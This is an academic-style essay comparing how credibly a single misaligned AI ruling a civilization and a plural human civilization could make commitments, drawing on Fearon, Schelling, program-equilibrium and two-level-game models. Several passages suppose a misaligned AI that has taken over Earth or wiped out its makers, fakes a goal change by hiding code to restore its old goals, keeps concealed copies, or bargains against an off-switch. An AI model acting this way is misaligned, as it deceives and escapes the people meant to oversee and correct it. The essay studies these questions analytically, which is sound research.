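# Credible commitment by a unified misaligned AI and by a plural human-aligned civilization

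## The two civilizations and what it means to commit

A credible commitment is a pledge that others believe the pledger will keep. Such pledges matter when people, firms or states could gain from a deal that nobody can force them to honor. Political scientists use the idea to explain why wars happen even though settling would save both sides lives and money. AI researchers study it because machines may come to bargain on behalf of people or in place of them.

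Suppose that in the distant future a civilization from Earth meets another one, and the two must divide resources or fight. Would the outsiders trust a promise more if it came from a single AI that had taken control of Earth's civilization, or from a human society whose members still argued with one another?

### The two actors and their meeting

The *unified AI* is a single AI that controls a whole civilization and pursues one stable goal. It is misaligned, meaning its goal conflicts with human values. The *plural civilization* is human-aligned, but several groups with different values share power in it and can block one another.

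*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. The unified AI would fit that description within its own civilization. The plural civilization might too, since Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton and allows a singleton to contain a great variety of agents with their own goals. Strictly, neither would still be a singleton once the two could reach each other, because Bostrom's definition excludes a world government on Earth if alien civilizations are within reach.

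Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model civilizations that expand at a common speed until they meet. They estimate that humanity or its descendants could meet such a civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each civilization will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. These estimates depend on a few inputs, chiefly the date at which humans appeared and the absence of visible aliens. They make no assumption about what happens after contact, when the civilizations might fight over territory or keep a peaceful border.

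The analysis depends mostly on two features of the setting. No authority stands above the parties, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, and the parties are close enough in strength for bargaining to be worthwhile. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that strategic models of conflict become uninteresting when one side is vastly stronger, because that side would lose almost nothing by fighting and so has little reason to negotiate.

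### Threats, promises and assurances

Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) defines a threat as a pledge to harm an opponent who acts against one's wishes. A promise is a pledge to benefit an opponent who goes along with them. Both are weak because keeping the pledge leaves the party that made it worse off. A party that makes a threat must carry out the punishment if the threat fails, and a party that makes a promise must provide the benefit if the promise succeeds.

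This difference affects how trust builds up. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* gives the example of five bargains in a row. Someone who has kept four promises has given the other side some reason to believe the fifth, but four successful threats give no reason to believe another, because nobody has seen the threatener act. The paper makes the natural assumption that a successful threat never has to be carried out.

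Threats also depend on an assurance, which is a promise not to harm or exploit the other side if it complies. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the victim's pain has to appear contingent on the victim's own behavior, so a threat needs a corresponding assurance, at least an implicit one. The WannaCry attack of 2017 lacked a credible one. Criminals linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each machine. The harm was plain, but victims had no reason to think that paying would undo it, and after a week about 300 had paid.

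That case comes from *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), a book on coercion between states. Pauly reports that strong states prevail only about a third of the time when they try to coerce, and blames what he calls the assurance dilemma. The steps that make a threat more believable make it harder for the target to believe it will be spared if it complies. Even a sincere coercer can face this dilemma. South African leaders refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about weapons. In other cases, the coercer leads a coalition and a member with larger demands may punish the target anyway, or the coercer learns something from the target's first concession and asks for more.

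The danger from coalition members clearly applies to a plural civilization but hardly to a unified AI. Escalating demands could be a problem for either, though an AI whose goal is never satisfied might find it especially hard to persuade anyone that one concession would be the last. Pauly's main evidence comes from four nuclear disputes (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran), so extending the argument to other kinds of actor is conjecture. Still, an actor could plausibly be good at making threats credible and bad at making assurances credible. For example, a machine that retaliates automatically can make formidable threats but may have no way to show that it will leave a compliant neighbor alone.

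### Ways of binding oneself

A commitment device is anything that makes a pledge costly or impossible to break. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, separate soft devices, which change a party's incentives (a fine for breaking one's word, say), from hard ones, which remove options altogether, as when an invading army burns its boats. They then sort devices along two further lines:

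- A *unilateral* device needs only the party that binds itself. A *multilateral* device, such as a legal contract, takes effect only when several parties consent.
- An *unconditional* commitment fixes an action whatever anyone else does. A *conditional* commitment makes the action depend on what others do or on outside events.

Whether a commitment is conditional can determine whether it works. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If one player pledges to cooperate unconditionally, the other still does better by defecting. But if one player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other does best by cooperating too. Unilateral conditional commitments are hard to construct, however. Dafoe and colleagues suggest this is probably because they require a party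 to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behavior. Taking a step that is hard to reverse is much simpler.

Simple steps can still be powerful. Slantchev describes a crisis in which two sides each decide whether to escalate. If both do, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, nothing changes. In the equilibrium he considers most realistic, each side escalates one time in five and loses 0.2 on average. But if one side first destroys its own ability to back down, in full view of the other, the opponent's best reply is to yield, and the committed side gains 1. This works only for the side that does it first, so both may rush to bind themselves in what game theorists call a commitment race.

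Automatic devices also go wrong. During the Cold War the United States kept bombers in the air that would head for their targets in a crisis, but the crews had orders to turn back at points outside Soviet territory unless they received an explicit command to attack. The rule made an attack less automatic so that a broken radio link would not start a war.

Two civilizations meeting for the first time would lack most of the commitment devices that people rely on every day. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts and specialized hardware, and note that each depends on some social infrastructure. Civilizations from different parts of the universe would share no courts and might know nothing of each other's past, so they would have to rely on irreversible acts and on machinery that the other side could inspect.

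### Why fight at all?

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational parties should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) turned this puzzle into what scholars now call the bargaining model of war.

In an illustration with Fearon's numbers, two sides dispute a resource worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 20. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives the first side between 30 and 70. These splits form the bargaining range. More generally, if side A wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs, as shares of the resource, are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so higher costs widen it.

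Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties may still fight. One is private information combined with a motive to bluff. In the illustration, no split can satisfy both sides once each puts its own chance of winning above 70 percent. If both felt sure of winning, for example, each would hold out for 80. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan could not easily correct Russia's mistake, because Russia would have discounted a bare claim to strength, and a convincing explanation of Japan's war plan might have ruined the plan.

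The other reason is a commitment problem, which can cause war even between parties that know everything about each other. It takes several forms.

The simplest case is a first-strike advantage. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 75 percent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 55 to either side, and no division of 100 can give both sides 55.

Shifts in power cause trouble more slowly. A side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to refrain from using its new strength, so its declining neighbor may prefer to fight now. Fearon extends the model to a series of periods and shows that the declining side, B, attacks when

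δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rising side's chances of victory now and later, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight each side gives to the next period relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9 and war inflicts losses on B equal to a fifth of what is at stake in one period, a rise from 50 to 56 percent is enough to trigger an attack. The more patient the two sides are, the smaller the rise needed to trigger an attack, because the right-hand side falls towards zero as δ approaches 1. Civilizations that planned over millions of years would presumably be very patient.

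Finally, the thing in dispute may be a source of power. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 largely because the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there. Matter and energy would pose the same problem for expanding civilizations, because whoever receives them can use them to take more.

Fearon allows a third, weaker explanation, which is that what the parties are disputing may look impossible to divide. Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even then. The parties could toss a coin for the whole resource, and in the illustration the toss would be worth 50 to each of them instead of 30. The obstacle is that the loser may refuse to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

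### Three differences in one comparison

The unified AI differs from the plural civilization in at least three ways. It has one decision-maker instead of many, its values are misaligned rather than human, and it thinks and acts as a machine, while the civilization is usually pictured as moving at human speed and being open to view in the ways human institutions are. Any of these differences could affect whether an outsider believes a pledge, and each could exist without the others.

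The two civilizations differ in how many decision-makers they have. Fearon's model fits a unified AI better than a plural civilization because it assumes that each state acts as one rational agent and sets aside wars that leaders start because others will suffer the consequences. In a plural civilization, a deal may need approval at home, and leaders may lose political support if they break their word. Goldstein doubts that this difference matters much. He applies the same bargaining model to a lone superintelligence, a swarm of identical agents and a government of many different AIs, and holds that the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players. That seems right once the game is fixed, but a player's ability to bind itself is part of the game, and the player's internal structure may well determine it.

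Values affect whether the two sides have a bargaining range. One is sure to exist only if neither side prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average size. An AI that cared only about holding at least 80 of the 100 units would gain nothing from a peaceful settlement at 60 and might prefer to gamble. Being a single agent doesn't produce such a goal, and a council of fanatics could share it. A single ruling AI need not be misaligned, either, since Bostrom includes a friendly superintelligence among his possible singletons. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the number of powerful AIs and their alignment as separate matters. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. A world with one AI therefore has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, while a world with a great many AIs is plural but not human-aligned, because about 90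 percent of them don't share human values.

The contrast between machines and humans is the easiest to separate from the others, because a plural civilization could also send machines to negotiate. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) foresees an arms race among AI assistants to make stronger commitments for the people they serve. It compares these assistants to a driver who wins a game of chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the car. It also expects that they could make commitments that others can verify, which would help with promises as well as threats.

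Machines would bring speed and its dangers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms contributed to the crash, though they did not cause it, and they acted faster than their human overseers could respond. Machines would not necessarily be transparent, either. Goldstein expects the inner workings of AI systems to be so hard to interpret that they would become a separate cause of war, because each side would be unsure of the other's strength.

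Nearly all the available evidence bears on only one of the three differences. Democracies and autocracies differ in how many people can block a decision, but humans run both. Tests of current AI systems provide some evidence about how machines negotiate, but very little about a machine with one fixed goal and control of a civilization.

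## Formal models of a unified AI that binds itself

The case that a unified AI would commit well starts from the fact that it is software, which outsiders can in principle read and the AI itself could rewrite. An AI that promises peace could show others the code that will decide whether it attacks, whereas a human leader can offer only words and gestures that require sacrifice. Game theorists have found large gains from commitments of this kind, mostly in small games with two players and known payoffs. These gains depend on assumptions that two civilizations meeting in space would struggle to satisfy.

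### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player writes a program to choose its move, and a shared computer runs all the programs together. Because programs are also text, one program can read another before it acts.

This example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, with the payoffs used in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016). The first number in each cell is player A's payoff, and the second is player B's.

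| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the ordinary game, each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. If both instead submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts don't match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. It doesn't require repeated play, reputation or a court. The idea predates the term, as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in papers from 1984 and 1988.

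Under Tennenholtz's general theorem, almost any deal can be a program equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what they could secure if the others did their worst. In the example, that minimum is 1. Suppose that when the two programs recognize each other, A defects 40 percent of the time and B always cooperates. A then averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2. B would still submit the program, because any other text triggers defection and leaves B with 1 at best. So the device can sustain this lopsided deal just as well as fair cooperation. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing their program if the other's always defects.

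Exact matching is also fragile. Critch points out that two copies of the program will defect against each other if one has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change how it runs, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Civilizations that developed separately would be very unlikely to write identical programs.

Critch's alternative is a program that searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two such programs both cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, although they seem bound to deadlock because each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate. Critch reports that he put the puzzle to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first.

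The programs cooperate because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. This conditional can be proved from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem the proof that both programs are looking for exists. Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which real computers could search for.

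The two programs no longer need to match, but small differences in design can still matter a great deal. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found pairs of programs that cooperate where one would expect defection, and pairs that defect where one would expect cooperation, even when each program is fully transparent to the other. One question they left open was what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that the second program cooperates while the first defects, however long the proofs they may search for. An actor that trusted strangers by default would therefore be open to exploitation.

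Programs can also cooperate without proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the simulated opponent does. Because each program sometimes cooperates without simulating, two of them won't simulate each other forever. This method works even against programs that are hard to interpret, which would be useful if the other mind were alien.

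### Showing a secret only to a party that has bound itself

Program games deal with the temptation to cheat. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the approach to private information, the other main cause of war in Fearon's account.

In their example, one country offers another a share of a disputed territory, and if the second country refuses, they fight. The second country knows whether its army is weak or strong, but the first doesn't. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, which a strong country refuses. Inspectors could reveal the army's strength, but they would also learn which of two places is the second country's weak point. The first country would not attack a place at random, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, but it would attack if it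 knew the weak point. A strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out and fight a war that both sides would rather have avoided.

A conditional commitment device removes the dilemma by binding the second country to open its bases if and only if the first has bound itself to the agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices the parties can reach, in equilibrium, any achievable outcome that leaves each at least as well off as it would be under the others' harshest punishment. These outcomes include the efficient ones, in which no party could do better without another doing worse. Earlier work on commitment devices had to exclude outcomes in which a party would gain by lying about itself, but that restriction is unnecessary here because disclosure comes with proof, which makes lying impossible.

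That is one of several demanding assumptions. Each device must be able to read the others and respond to them. The parties must start with the same beliefs about what secrets each might hold, and they need a source of random numbers that they all trust. If one party deviates, the others must be able to share their secrets with each other while hiding them from the deviator.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also build a program that does not depend on exact matching. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε to avoid endless simulation. A deviator can exploit this to gain at most *u*((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1), where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. With ε at 1 percent, that is about 2 percent of *u*. They call the result an idealized standard and say no present human institution or AI system has the transparency and commitment ability it requires.

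### Changing what one wants

A program that reads other programs binds an AI's actions. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) propose the more radical idea that an AI could bind itself by changing its goals.

Promises and threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would work against the goals of whoever made them. An AI can make both believable by visibly rewriting its goals so that it cares strongly about not breaking its word. This may also serve its original goals. For example, an AI that wants only paperclips could end up with more of them if it also made itself care about keeping its word.

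Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an AI to change its own goals: it expects the change to serve its old goals better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. An AI far stronger than anything around it has no reason to make such a change. One that faces a few powerful peers, as a unified AI would if it met another civilization, has good reason to make some changes. If many equally strong AIs were competing and barely surviving, each might give up nearly everything it originally wanted to become a more attractive ally or a more frightening enemy.

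The technique can be used to extract concessions as well as to build trust. Suppose two parties must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has rewritten its goals so that it regards any share below 80 percent as a disaster, the other will probably accept $20. If both have done so, both get nothing. An AI could likewise rewrite its goals so that it hates giving in, which would make its own blackmail more convincing or make blackmailing it futile.

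A unified AI would not always want to bind itself to honesty. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is weak destroys it, one who knows it is strong leaves, and one who is unsure only raids the fields. If the AI cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. The AI then loses everything half the time. If everyone knows the AI can lie, its claims carry no information and it suffers only the raid. An AI might therefore prefer to remain able to lie, but once others know it could make itself honest, refusing to do so looks suspicious.

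This argument is in some tension with the idea of a unified AI, whose supposed advantage is a single stable goal. Outsiders would find it hard to tell an AI that edits its goals to suit each negotiation from one that would change them for anyone who offered enough.

### Whether the code on display is in charge

All of this assumes that the code outsiders see is the code that actually runs. In Tennenholtz's model it is, because the shared computer runs exactly the programs it receives, but two civilizations would have no such computer. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that a party must somehow demonstrate that the code it shares governs its behavior.

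Duclaux and colleagues model programs that each see only partial information about their opponent. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. They prove that if both players can do this, and neither picks its program at random, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game in which neither side randomizes its moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means mutual defection. Reading code then brings no gains, since neither side can reward or punish what it cannot see. The theorem covers the extreme case, and smaller doubts do less damage. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency allowed more cooperation.

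Testing a program is a weak substitute for reading it. As Duclaux and colleagues note, an observer who tests a program on a set of cases learns nothing about how it behaves in others, so the program can cheat in those without being detected. Tests deter cheating only if the program cannot tell them apart from real encounters, and an AI could easily tell an inspection from a war over a galaxy.

Copies make verification harder. Even if outsiders could verify every line of code in one machine, they would still have to rule out a second machine, elsewhere in a territory of many galaxies, running different code and held in reserve. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each side place a copy of itself in a sealed box, where the copies could read each other's code and report only their commitments. The box would erase everything if a copy tried to leak anything else. This would protect private information,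 but it would not prove that the copy in the box matches the system that commands the fleet.

Even genuine code may be difficult to read. In a neural network, commitments may exist only implicitly in a vast set of numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated, which developers in two alien civilizations would not have done.

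### Who could hold it to its word?

An actor that can write a pledge into its own code can presumably remove it later. Miller and colleagues point out that this ability to self-modify weakens reputation, the usual remedy. A person who cheats one partner loses the trust of later partners, but an AI could cheat, rewrite itself to be trustworthy, and show the new code to the next partner. Because a bad reputation would harm the AI less, others have less reason to rely on its reputation.

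The objection is weaker against a pledge that has become part of what the AI wants. An AI judges any proposed change to itself by its current goals, so one that cares about keeping its word would not want to stop caring. The danger is that the change to its goals was never genuine. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that, before the change, hides a kind of virus near its own code to restore the old goals later. After the change, the AI would not want this and might devote a lot of resources to searching for such traps. Outsiders would also know that this was possible and would trust the change less.

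Goals can also drift through a series of honest bargains. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer that allies with a thumbtack maximizer, and both agree to value the two products equally. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The deal is worth taking under their new values, so the original paperclip maximizer ends up working against paperclips. An AI could guard against this by accepting only changes that also serve all its earlier goals, but a new ally would then have less reason to believe that the new goals will last.

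People who distrust themselves, or whom others distrust, usually rely on someone else to hold them to their commitments. Dafoe and colleagues observe that cooperation often rests on institutions that link one interaction to the next or attach outside rewards and penalties to a pledge. A unified AI has no such institutions inside its own territory, where no court can overrule it, no rival can replace it, and no electorate can punish it for a breach. An equally strong neighbor could retaliate, but then the neighbor's strength would keep the peace whether or not the AI had promised anything.

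None of these models accounts for distance. A message between two copies of an AI that are 1,000 light-years apart takes at least 1,000 years to arrive. A treaty signed at one edge of a territory that wide would bind nobody at the other edge for at least that long, unless every copy already ran a rule that anticipated it. Copies and successors that adapt to local conditions might also come to want different things. Theorists call such a change in goals a type shift, and it makes an actor's earlier signals a poor guide to its later conduct. An AI that copied itself very carefully might avoid this, and Miller and colleagues' point that an AI normally wants to preserve its goals suggests that it would try. No one knows whether it could succeed over hundreds of millions of years.

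Miller and colleagues argue that an AI spread across light-years would find it harder to coordinate a deception, so its actions would tend to reveal its true goals to outsiders. They add that an AI expecting to meet its equals someday might treat life on Earth better or worse depending on how it thought those equals would judge it. If a misaligned AI had wiped out its makers, that record would count against it in its first negotiation.

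### Growth as a broken promise

Even an AI that sincerely intended to keep its promises could alarm others by growing more powerful. Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power, like those in Fearon's model, lie behind several kinds of commitment problem. Goldstein applies this to AI and humanity in a two-round model. If the parties fight in the first round, the winner keeps the spoils in both rounds. If they make a deal, they bargain again in the second round, when the AI is stronger.

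Suppose 100 units are at stake in each of two rounds, and war permanently destroys a fifth of them. Humanity has a 90 percent chance of winning now but only a 10 percent chance later. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × (80 + 80) = 144 to humanity. The most the AI can offer for peace in the first round is all 100 units. In the second round, the AI could win an average of 0.9 × 80 = 72 by fighting, so it will accept no less, and humanity gets at most 28. Peace is therefore worth at most 128 to humanity, so humanity attacks. The AI would be willing to promise a larger share later, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was strong. If humanity's chance of winning fell only to 60 percent, humanity could count on at least 0.6 × 80 = 48 in the second round, and a peace worth 148 would be possible.

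Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift. AI systems improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may eventually improve themselves, with each gain speeding up the next. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because the parties can often keep adjusting their bargain when power shifts gradually. Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

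Some deals themselves shift power between the parties. If humans persuade an AI to accept an off-switch, the AI becomes weaker as soon as it agrees, and if they grant it even a limited right to improve itself, they become weaker, so there is no neutral compromise. An outside civilization that wanted a way to disable a unified AI would face the same problem.

Goldstein proposes a cap on the growth of AI capabilities, including a ban on AI systems improving other AI systems. A cap between civilizations would work only as well as they could verify it, and secret research in a distant galaxy would be hard to detect. But Goldstein is considering young AI systems of roughly human power. Miller and colleagues suggest that science may eventually run out of useful things to discover, in which case old civilizations would all have the same technology. Power could then shift only through territory and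 resources, which are easier to observe than research. A unified AI might therefore be much easier to live with if it met its neighbors after its technology had matured.

### Patience instead of pledges

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson asks whether a superintelligence needs to bind itself. The AI in the paper gives no weight to human welfare and wants something that people produce, such as zinc for paperclips. Thompson first assumes that a government can punish the AI for theft, then removes humanity's protections one at a time.

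The version closest to a unified AI has no government able to punish it and no rival to which people could flee. In each period the AI can buy zinc, steal all of it, or tax, which means taking some and leaving people enough to make production worthwhile. Stealing everything yields *S* at once but only *s* in each later period, because people stop producing much. Taxing yields *T* in every period, where *S* > *T* > *s*. With δ again standing for the weight on the next period, taxing pays at least as well as stealing if

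δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If stealing brings in 10 once and 1 each period thereafter, while taxing brings in 4 every period, the AI will tax as long as its discount factor δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be more patient than that. On this account, people avoid the worst outcome unless the AI is impatient and they can neither punish it nor leave. The AI might even bind itself, for example with a fixed tax rate, if people would produce enough extra in return.

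The AI has this reason for restraint only if robbing its victims lowers their output. A region of untouched stars would yield the same income whoever held it before. In that case *s* is no lower than *T*, and no δ below 1 satisfies the condition, so even a patient AI would take the stars. It would have a reason to spare a neighbor only if the neighbor made something that the AI could not make itself with as few resources.

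In Fearon's model, patience also makes a declining side more willing to attack. A long-lived AI might be willing to tax a productive neighbor for a billion years but attack immediately if that neighbor began to catch up.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to deal with people, so it has no future income to protect. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. The AI's best option may still be to pay in advance for zinc that people have not yet produced. It does so if β, the weight it gives to a slightly later payoff, is at least the value of ignoring people divided by the value of trading with them. If trade is worth 5 to it and ignoring them is worth 3, β must be at least 0.6. Paying first gets around the commitment problem because the AI, which people don't trust, no longer has to promise anything. People, who are weaker,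 make the promise instead, and they have reason to keep it because the AI can seize what little they have.

### Threats come more easily than assurances

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments dual-use. An AI that could commit to erasing private information after seeing it would be a safer partner. But the ability to commit would also make extortion like the WannaCry attack more profitable, because victims would be more willing to pay. The lopsided deal in the program game and the demand for $80 out of $100 are theoretical examples of this dual use.

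In the models, a perfectly transparent unified AI can make credible threats as readily as credible assurances, and can commit to unfair deals as readily as fair ones. When transparency is imperfect, one kind of commitment can be credible without the other, mainly because threats and assurances require different kinds of proof. To make a threat credible, the AI has to show that one weapon exists and will fire under stated conditions. It could build a separate machine for this and let outsiders examine it. To make an assurance credible, it has to show that nothing it controls will attack, including copies the outsiders have never seen and successors that do not yet exist. A single hidden copy could make the assurance worthless without weakening the threat.

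As the AI grows stronger, it also loses less by carrying out a threat, while its promises of restraint become harder to believe. The absence of internal checks probably matters more for assurances than for threats, too. An automatic weapon can carry out a threat without a court or an electorate to enforce it, but a promise not to build another weapon next century needs someone in a position to object.

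None of these models compares threats and assurances directly, so this ranking is an inference from their assumptions. It also has exceptions, since a unified AI could pay in advance, hand over something valuable as security, or give up territory that it would need for an attack. These steps reassure the other side without requiring it to trust the AI's code, but the AI must sacrifice something that it would not have to sacrifice to make a threat.

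## Formal models of a civilization with internal checks

Unlike a unified AI, a plural civilization would contain many people who could block its leaders, so its negotiators could promise only what those people would accept. Political scientists have modeled this kind of bargaining for decades, mostly with presidents and legislatures in mind. They find that people who can reject a deal can improve its terms but can also prevent it. They have studied promises of restraint less, though an outside civilization might care about those more.

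### Negotiators with their hands tied

Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". If the law fixes a government's position and the legislature will not meet in time to change it, foreign negotiators gain nothing by pressing for more. Later scholars named this idea the Schelling conjecture. Schelling also warned that a negotiator bound to a fixed position may demand more than the other side can give.

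*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiations as a two-level game. Negotiators first reach a tentative deal, and then each side's constituents accept or reject it as a whole. Putnam calls the second step ratification, even when there is no formal vote. For example, labor unions can refuse to ratify an austerity program by withholding their cooperation. A side's *win-set* is the set of deals its constituents would accept, and a deal is possible only if it lies in both win-sets.

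In the earlier dispute over 100 units, war is worth 30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives side A between 30 and 70. One standard prediction is the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Here that is an even split, where each side gains 20 and the product is 400. If A's ratifiers wrongly believe that A has an 80 percent chance of winning, they value war at 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 and reject any split that gives A less. The best remaining split by Nash's criterion gives A 60 and B 40, so A gets 10 more units because its ratifiers are overconfident.

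If B's ratifiers also insist on at least 45, A can get no more than 55 and no deal is possible. B's demand alone would have been harmless, since B was going to get 50 anyway. Combined with A's demand, it leads to a war that leaves each side with 30.

Putnam gives real examples of both effects. American negotiators repeatedly warned Panama that a canal treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but each was rejected in one capital or the other for domestic reasons.

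Divisions at home can also enlarge a win-set. Suppose 90 percent of constituents would accept deal X but not deal Y, while the other 10 percent would accept either. Only X can win a majority. If the 90 percent instead split evenly, half accepting only X and half only Y, either deal could pass with 55 percent.

Foreign negotiators may find allies on the other side. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. Putnam argues that the deal was possible because a powerful minority in each government already wanted what the foreigners were demanding. An outside civilization might find such allies in a plural civilization but would find none in a unified AI. These allies would make a deal easier to reach, though they might also help the outsiders get better terms.

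### Constraints on both sides, and ratifiers who plan ahead

Many early models constrained only one negotiator. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, constrained both. A tightly constrained negotiator still does better than if neither side were constrained, provided the other side's constraint is low or medium. But when the two sides lack information about each other, the result can be the opposite of what Schelling predicted. In one equilibrium, the talks last so long that both sides end up worse off than they would have been without constraints. Two civilizations meeting for the first time would know little about each other's politics, so they could easily face this problem.

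In most of these models, ratifiers only compare the proposed deal with no deal, so a ratifier who prefers any deal to none never affects the outcome. In Humphreys's *Strategic Ratification*, the ratifier can also turn down an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. The negotiators take turns making offers, and if either the other negotiator or the ratifier rejects an offer, the talks go to another round. Delay hurts everyone, but patient players less.

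In one of Humphreys's examples, two negotiators divide a dollar and one of them passes a small part of her share to a ratifier. If the ratifier is more patient than her negotiator, the outcome is the same as if the other side were bargaining directly with the ratifier. When both negotiators value a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now, the one who responds to the first offer gets about 47 cents without a ratifier. If she has a ratifier who values that dollar at 99 cents, she gets about 91 cents.

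A unified AI might be very patient on its own. Humphreys's result suggests that a plural civilization with impatient leaders could match that patience by giving a veto to a body that cares about outcomes centuries away. That body must have a stake in the outcome, because a ratifier who gets nothing from either side's offer has no reason to hold out for a better one.

A negotiator gains from a ratifier who takes a more extreme position on the issue that divides the two sides, but she can lose from one who disagrees with her about something on which both negotiators agree. Suppose two civilizations dispute a border but want the same inspection rules, while one side's ratifiers want different rules. The other side can win the ratifiers' votes by conceding on inspections, and so give up less territory. When the negotiators are very impatient and have little to divide, a ratifier can leave both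 of them worse off.

*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) finds that when voters choose leaders for what they will do next, hawkish leaders may reject deals that would benefit both sides. In extreme cases, they may accept worse deals than dovish leaders would.

### Public pledges and the cost of backing down

Leaders can also bind themselves by pledging in public. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a penalty at home that grows as the public confrontation continues. By watching who keeps escalating, each leader learns whether the other would rather fight than settle.

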